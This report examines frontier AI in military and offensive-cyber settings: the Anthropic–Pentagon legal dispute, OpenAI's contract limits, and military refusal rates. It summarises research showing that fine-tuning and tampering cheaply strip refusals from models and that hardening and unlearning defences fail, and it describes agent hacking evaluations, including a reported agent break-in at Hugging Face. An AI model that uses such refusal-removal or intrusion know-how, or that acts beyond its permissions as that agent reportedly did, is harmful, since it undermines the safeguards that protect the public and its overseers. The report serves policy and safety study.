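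Anthropic's main argument, which Amodei made to the Pentagon, is that Claude is not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move its work to another supplier.

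The government barely answered him on reliability. It relied on its authority and its loss of trust in the company, and never set out to show in court that Claude could safely run a weapon. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so a more reliable Claude might not have settled the matter. Its objection to surveillance is partly a complaint that the law is out of date. The government's position is strongest here, because legislatures normally deal with such complaints.

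Anthropic could not have refused service in the middle of a Claude Gov operation, as some feared a supplier might, because it could not see the operation or stop it. If an officer had broken the usage policy, Claude would have kept running, and Anthropic could only have made a contract claim afterwards, if it ever found out. Only a refusal trained into the model could have hindered the officer.

### What the courts decided

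Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because different courts hear challenges under the two laws Hegseth had used. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law at issue there covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the court held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage or subversion. It also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

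By then the government had changed its argument. In March Michael had told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions, and in the summer the government's lawyers said that access to a running model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They feared instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it. The court answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it, and that many other defence suppliers could do the same thing. That is a fair answer to the government's case, since the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a well-hidden change. It is not a full technical answer, because the court didn't need to decide how good the tests are.

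The court also found signs that the official reasons were a pretext. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who had been conducting the negotiations, wrote this assessment. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. But the court left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

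Anthropic did worse in its challenge under the second law, which was heard by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of the order, in which the judges wrote that a refusal by Anthropic prompted the designation.

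On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The second law refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and the majority read it as not requiring hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model after delivery.

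The majority's reasoning fits the technology better than the government's original claim about a remote off switch. A trained refusal stays with the model after delivery, and nobody at Anthropic has to trigger it. But the same reasoning could also apply to every other large AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some things, and some of those things may be lawful for an army. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warned that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its stated needs.

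The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the split. The courts also disagreed about whether the same events amounted to retaliation. The California court found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Both explanations have support in the record, because the threats came after both the refusal and the newspaper coverage of the dispute.

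For now both rulings stand. The California order blocks the government-wide ban, the first designation and Hegseth's boycott, but under the second law the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic out of its contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the case again, if necessary before all its judges. In the petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company accused the majority of turning a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor.

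The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a prediction on, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win.

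### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement the day after Hegseth's deadline. It listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scoring. It told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than that list. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had refused. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy and could revise it. Its current directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so the clause may already exclude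 very little.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. In the published wording, a date appears only beside the 2023 directive, in the sentence about testing systems before use. The sentence about human control has no date. An unpublished part of the contract may tie that sentence to today's laws and policies, but OpenAI hasn't released enough to tell.

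A few days later, on 2 March, OpenAI announced firmer limits on surveillance. It added wording against the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers, and said that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its services. However, the new wording prohibits only intentional surveillance and begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws".

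Amodei dismissed the technical protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which the press later obtained. He was describing a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business, and the comparison is less flattering to Anthropic than he implied. Anthropic's contract prohibited more than OpenAI's does, but Anthropic had no way of knowing whether the Pentagon complied. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it can watch for violations and block requests. OpenAI also argues that a model kept in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon, a technical claim that needs separate examination.

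The Pentagon therefore let OpenAI have much more control over a running model than Anthropic had ever had. This choice makes more sense if the Pentagon mainly wanted the words "all lawful purposes" and was willing to accept the classifiers than if it mainly feared a supplier interfering mid-operation. In two documents in The Intercept's collection, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to keep refusals to a minimum, though both parties call the documents drafts.

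### Changing suppliers

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Vincent also reports Michael's claim that users of Maven, military software made by the data company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had run the dispute, so he had an incentive to call the replacement a success. But even if the new models were slightly worse, the Pentagon had replaced a supplier within about seven months of the break.

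According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's Claude in the bombing of Iran despite Hegseth's order. Other agencies began using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, while the government was arguing in court that the company was a security risk.

Anthropic's refusal did cause problems for the Pentagon. Michael called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake and said its first aim now was to have several. That makes sense for an army, since the best model changes every few months. It also weakens the bargaining position of the next company that wants to set a limit, because the department will already have competitors' models installed. Google and xAI signed agreements for classified networks soon after the break, and Hegseth's January order covers every new contract for AI services.

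A contract limit binds one supplier, and only for as long as the customer needs that supplier. Anthropic's two prohibitions meant that its engineers would not help build a weapon with Claude, but they did not stop the Pentagon from looking elsewhere for a model to put in one. Withholding that help can hurt a customer, because installed models become outdated quickly and an agency that loses its supplier also loses the next version. A company under pressure from its government can sue in the United States, as Anthropic did with mixed results, but in many other countries it would have no such recourse.

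If all the leading companies refused together, that would be a much more serious obstacle, but by the end of February at least one had agreed to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes". Even if they all refused, the Pentagon could use open-weight models, though it would lose the makers' help and a few months of progress.

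## Changing what a model will do: removing refusals and adding skills

An army that obtains a model may find that it won't answer soldiers' questions. In March 2026 EdgeRunner, an American company that builds AI models for military use, published a test of 34 models on 221 military questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered about 4 per cent of them.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals with few resources. Adding skills takes data, computing power and expert help, and the gain can be small.

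EdgeRunner's own product shows that adding skills to a model need not remove its refusals. The company further trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records of military material. The original model refused 97.0 per cent of the 221 questions, and the military version refused 96.7 per cent.

### How often models refuse soldiers

US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, give results that vary enormously from one company's models to another's:

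| Model | Answered | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without step-by-step reasoning) | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B with refusals removed | 69.5% | 29.0% |

In the remaining cases, the model mostly evaded the question or returned nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank response 12.8 per cent of the time. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blank responses to filters running outside the model, which they think a supplier could easily remove for a military customer.

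The veterans deliberately chose questions that a model might consider unsafe, so the test doesn't show how often a soldier doing ordinary work would meet a refusal. It also counts wrong answers as answers. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in the results because it sells an alternative to the models that did badly.

Still, the companies have made different choices, and a ministry can simply pick a model that refuses less. DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download, refused least among the general-purpose models. Some models, such as Kimi K3, will attempt even hacking attacks without alteration.

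### Why refusals are cheap to remove

The later training, or fine-tuning, that teaches a model to refuse leaves its earlier abilities largely intact. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), wrote that fine-tuning usually adds a minimal "wrapper" and rarely alters the model's underlying abilities. Someone who removes refusals therefore does not need to teach the model those abilities again.

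Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind much of ChatGPT, on just ten examples. This cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. They tested it with 330 instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's rules prohibited. Fine-tuning also made Meta's Llama 2 comply with harmful instructions.

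OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the weakness was that it let customers train the model at all. Screening the customers' examples would have helped only partly, because Qi and colleagues got a similar result with ten examples that contained nothing openly toxic. But a company that sells fine-tuning can withdraw the altered model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which surveys this research, calls the removal of safety training "irreversible" once weights are public, and cites a team that did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing.

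Companies have put far more work into safety training since those old models were released, but the result hasn't changed. In August 2025, OpenAI's own researchers brought the larger gpt-oss model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0 per cent, while its scores on hard science questions held up.

The broadest test so far is *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways and scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. They counted only versions that kept at least 90 per cent of the original's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Tampering could still push every model above 0.74, and the ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

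The condition about general ability matters. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and maximised only compliance, one model's score on the general test fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent. The model would agree to almost any request but be little use in carrying it out. A clumsy attempt can ruin a model, but a competent team can avoid this by checking that the model keeps its general ability.

Most of the 21 models were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer. In a preliminary trial on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after tampering was 0.93, higher than the smaller version's. The strongest open models are many times larger, which makes them more expensive to retrain, but there is no sign that their size makes their refusals harder to remove.

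EdgeRunner had less success removing refusals. The share of questions that its model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while performance on other military tasks fell by about 2 per cent on average. But the altered model still refused 29 per cent of the questions, and the company concluded that it would have to build in willingness to answer earlier in training to eliminate refusals. OpenAI's much lower refusal rate suggests that better resources help, though the two teams used different questions and methods.

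Training can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless, commonly used examples weakened them somewhat, and Hossain and colleagues saw the same with newer models. A ministry that trains a chatbot on its own paperwork could end up with one that helps a disgruntled employee do something dangerous. This won't always happen, as EdgeRunner's first version kept refusing requests, but the ministry would have to test for it.

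### Why adding skills is harder

Teaching a model a new skill requires good examples or practice tasks, enough computing power to train on them, and a way to tell good work from bad. In programming, a computer can do much of the judging because the code either runs or doesn't. But an experienced officer has to review a plan for moving a brigade across a river. That review takes time, and officers may disagree. Much of the best training material is also secret or was never written down.

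Facts are the easiest thing to add to a model. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), EdgeRunner's report on its militarised model, compares it with GPT-5, a far more capable general model. The company wrote the four sets of test questions, which cover combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The small model matched or beat GPT-5 on all four, except at one setting on the medical set and one on the general set. Militarising the model barely lowered its scores on general tests, and it can run on a device with no network connection.

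But the tests consist of questions with answers taken from official doctrine, so a high score shows that the model has learned the doctrine, not that it could plan an operation or control a drone. Only the company has reported the results.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it through further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods and tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. They compared the result with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level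 in both fields.

In biology the model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's tests, it beat o3 on one, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The training barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not uncover any hidden ability. Most of its failures came from mismanaging its time, giving up on promising approaches too soon and having trouble using its tools, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. Wallace and colleagues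 tried several other ways of improving the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

This suggests that a government wanting a better hacking agent might do best to wait for newer open models. To serve ordinary customers, every AI developer is trying to fix the weaknesses that limited gpt-oss, and each new open model includes the improvements for free. AISI's tests found that hacking skill in open models rose quickly over the following year.

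OpenAI's study has limits, some of which it lists. OpenAI used a fairly small training set and basic software around the model. It did not give rival open models the same hostile training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI was also deciding whether to release the model, and the findings supported doing so. Still, most developers had published less, usually reporting only how often the released version refused.

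For this report, the study's largest gap is its choice of attacker. A budget of a few million dollars is large for a criminal gang but small for a major intelligence service. The hacking material also included no "zero-days", real flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A state hacking agency may have a collection of these, along with staff who found them and can judge a model's attempts. The study therefore gives a fair idea of what a rich private group could have done in 2025, but probably understates what a few governments could do.

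### Safeguards meant to survive a new owner

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals, so researchers have looked for ways to make this slow and expensive, ideally about as expensive as training a new model. Hossain and colleagues tested five versions of a Llama model that other teams had hardened against such training, then applied seven hardening methods to three models. Most of these defenses made little difference to a determined attacker.

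One of the five, TAR, did lower the worst score by 0.12. But the model hardened with TAR scored only about 18 per cent on a general test before any tampering, against 45 per cent for the unhardened model. Few customers would accept such a loss of ability. Some methods did much better when the researchers limited the attack to a short run with very little harmful data. In the best case, the safeguard cut compliance after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a safeguard might stop a careless hobbyist and would catch some of the accidental erosion, but a government has no reason to limit its attack in this way.

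Developers of these methods often report that a safeguard withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. When other teams attack the same safeguards, the best withstand only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues take this comparison from an earlier review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which lists 16 unsolved problems and describes the field as nascent.

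Other researchers try to delete the dangerous knowledge itself, an approach called unlearning. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these techniques have mostly hidden the knowledge rather than deleted it, and further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back.

The most durable safeguard so far is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and AISI, trained several models from scratch without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed more than 8 per cent of all documents, many of them presumably harmless. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens (word fragments), meant to teach them the missing material. That was more than ten times what earlier safeguards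 had withstood, and the models showed no loss of unrelated ability.

OpenAI had filtered less strictly for gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. If both results hold for larger models, a developer has to remove nearly everything on a subject to get much protection.

Filtering training data has limits as a defence against a state. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, and no defence the team tried withstood an attacker who combined this with further training. A government has archives and specialists to supply what is missing. Hacking knowledge is also harder to filter out than dangerous biology, which is a fairly distinct body of text. Much of what a hacker knows is ordinary programming and network administration,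 and few customers would probably want a model trained without it. The experiment also used models of only 6.9 billion parameters, and filtering does not affect the capable models already in circulation.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

A customer who trains a model on harmful material may change its behavior in ways they didn't intend. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write sabotaged software might start giving harmful personal advice.

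Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, so the altered model does badly on some questions and fine on others. They varied the training schedule for one narrow task but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated ones, which fits the idea that it changes something general in the model.

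The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that any military model will turn malicious. Removing refusals is different from training on harmful content, and it isn't obvious that a field manual counts as harmful content. EdgeRunner saw almost no loss on general tests after training on its military records. But the tests it names mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, and none measures whether the model gives hostile advice.

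The risk seems greater for a customer that wants a model to deceive people or sabotage systems, because the model might also mislead the customer's own staff about routine matters such as fuel supplies. The effect is uneven, so a short acceptance test could easily miss it. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training gave some indication of how badly it would answer afterwards. Testers could perhaps use this to decide what to test.

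This complicates the film version of the scenario, in which the model is ruthless towards the enemy and perfectly dependable towards its owners. Removing refusals is easy, but it may be considerably harder to produce a model that behaves badly only where its owners want it to.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon can't remove the refusals from a closed OpenAI model that it uses through OpenAI's cloud, however cheap that would be if it had the weights. It has to ask the company to remove them, and a document obtained by The Intercept suggests that it has asked.

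The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon, labelled P00003. The company's tasks in it include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

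OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's conflicting answers leave some doubt about whether this document is the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. When asked, the government's lawyer said this one was final, but hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without saying when. The Intercept is not a neutral party either, since it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024.

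A clerical mix-up is quite possible, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that a signed copy containing the phrase would be very embarrassing. A signed copy without the phrase would settle the matter, but neither side had produced a signed copy when the story appeared. The later agreement of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has a section on Mission Models under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text.

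The released papers don't say what kinds of request the Pentagon wanted the models to accept, or how few refusals would count as minimal. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something narrower. A model that refuses 95 per cent of difficult military questions is useless to an army. An army needs one that will discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal team, but that model could still refuse to help with a nerve agent.

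For the same reason, OpenAI's statement that it is not supplying "guardrails-off" models (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, 2026) doesn't rule out a model that refuses much less than the public version. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, but it is not known whether a Mission Model would.

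The court record on Claude Gov, Anthropic's less restrictive version of Claude for national security work, describes the rules and filters around the model better than the model itself. EdgeRunner tested only the commercial Claude models, so its figures don't show how often Claude Gov refuses a soldier's question or which requests it still refuses.

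## What AI agents can do in hacking tests

Even a model that no longer refuses hacking requests needs a scaffold, software that runs the model in a loop, before it can break into anything. The loop lets the model adjust its plan after every attempt.

If a company uses an agent to test its own network, the agent might first list the machines it can reach, then choose its next action based on the result. If an action fails, the agent gets the error message and can try something else.

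A chatbot may give the same advice as an agent, but its user has to try it, understand any error and describe what happened, which beginners find hard. In an earlier RAND study, people given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder hacking puzzles, even if they had some security background. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a ready-made agent from Anthropic. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Nobody gave it expert hints, though a person sometimes had to deal with a program that had hung.

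The second test also used newer models, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the loop. But the researchers didn't have to build a scaffold, and a government wouldn't have to either.

Puzzles like these are much easier than a whole operation, which may take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+* by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. AISI saw a similar problem in older models, which gained little from longer runs because they lost track of their work and planned badly. Newer models do much better with more time.

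### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Real intrusions go through several stages. The attackers survey the target to learn which machines and programs it uses. They get in through a weakness, such as out-of-date software or a stolen password. They collect more passwords and permissions on the first machine and use them to move to others. Finally they take what they came for, such as secret files or control of the whole network.

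AISI built a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", to test whether an agent can do most of this alone. The network has about 20 machines in four separate parts, and the attack takes 32 steps from the first survey to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, so the test doesn't cover the initial break-in.

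AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. AISI had first credited GPT-5.5 with 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With so few attempts, one lucky run can noticeably change a model's score.

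AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, but the model got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the result was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Later models have done better still on the 32-step attack. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10 attempts in July, TechInformed reported. According to The Decoder, AISI judged that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it access to the network. AISI had reached much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview three months earlier. But K3 never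 built a complete attack on any of the 41 real browser flaws, while the leading American models did so on 20, so an agent that can get through a badly protected network may still be poor at breaking well-made software.

As of 26 October, AISI had not listed a result for GPT-6 Astra on the 32-step attack. The closest substitute comes from Irregular's own set of ten long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of its attempts, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

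### Why small errors matter in a long attack

Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that success on one has no bearing on the next, and that a single failure ends the attack. The chance of finishing is then the chance of success on one step, multiplied by itself 32 times. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on each step finishes about 19 per cent of its attacks:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

An agent that completes 3 in 10 of its 32-step attacks must succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time, because 0.963³² ≈ 0.30.

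| Success on each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Model with this completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | |
| 93.1% | 10% | Kimi K3 |
| 95% | 19% | |
| 96.3% | 30% | Mythos Preview in April, GPT-5.5 in May |
| 98.4% | 60% | Newer version of Mythos Preview |
| 99% | 72% | |

On these assumptions, the newer version of Mythos Preview is only about two percentage points more reliable at each step than the older one, but it finished twice as many attacks. A sudden jump in completed attacks may therefore come from a fairly small improvement in reliability.

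Real steps vary in difficulty, and one step that an agent can't do will stop it, however reliable it is on the other 31. On the same simulation, the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a stall doesn't show whether the agent lacked the hacking skill for that step or couldn't sustain such a long task.

The steps also affect each other. A password found early may make several later steps easy, and a mistake about the network's layout may spoil everything that follows. The 96 per cent is therefore a rough average and a poor guide to any particular step.

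Retries can let a mediocre agent finish a long attack, provided a failed try has no effect on the next. An agent that succeeds on each step 80 per cent of the time would finish about one in 1,260 attacks of 32 steps if it had only one try at each step. With three tries, its success rate per step would rise to 99.2 per cent, and it would finish about 77 per cent of its attacks.

In a defended network, failed tries might alert a defender. If the same agent could retry without limit, it would make about eight failed tries over the whole attack. If each had a one in ten chance of alerting a defender who then shut the attack down, the agent would finish about 45 per cent of the time.

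Attackers can also try other targets. An attacker that doesn't care which company it breaks into could send an agent with a 30 per cent completion rate against ten similar networks, and would take over at least one about 97 per cent of the time. A spy agency that wants to get into one particular ministry can't switch targets.

### How fast the agents are improving

AISI also measures progress with short problems that each test one skill. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each problem, then finds the length beyond which a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of expert time.

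In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would almost triple it in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

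Other researchers have found similar rates. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete. AISI calculates that METR's results imply this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that adapted METR's method to hacking, estimates a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement makes the estimates more credible but is not conclusive, since all three groups use much the same method and test many of the same models.

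AISI's test problems are also becoming too short to measure the limits of new models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, so nobody can tell from these problems how much longer a task it could handle. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the problems and estimated the rest, with few timings for the longest ones. The doubling time is therefore uncertain, but the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

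### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels and attaches duties to each. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" for hacking if it removes an existing bottleneck, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
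- Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, the company had to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and had held back the largest training run until 28 August. It also announced that Astra's safeguards were now sufficient for release, though both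 this judgement and the Critical rating are OpenAI's own.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high. In one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one, apparently from its training data. OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 flaws that became public after the training data ended. As on ExploitBench, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

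OpenAI's trials on real, widely used software are better evidence. Its experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the software's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

After 29 hours, the agent had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The agent also broke into a protected operating system within 12 hours, going from an ordinary user's account to full control. These results fit the first condition fairly well, though one browser and one operating system are not enough to show that it holds for "many" systems.

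Irregular's tests support part of OpenAI's claim. The tests used current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a common database system and in an up-to-date mobile device. One of its browser attacks worked only because the testers had switched off a layer of protection. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

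That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the official browser release. Irregular may use "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does, or OpenAI may have given Astra more time and computing power. OpenAI has reasonably withheld the product names and details, since some users may not have installed a fix yet, but this means outsiders can't settle the question. OpenAI had incentives both for and against the label, which delayed the product and restricted its sale but also advertises how powerful it is. Even on the more modest reading, Astra can find serious new flaws in software that millions of people use, without human guidance.

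A government can't get all of these abilities with an ordinary account. OpenAI measured them using the special access it gives to selected testers and security teams. The ordinary version refuses much of this work. When OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to get around its refusals, the model still refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers as a backup to these refusals.

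### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and none of the security software that companies commonly use. An agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

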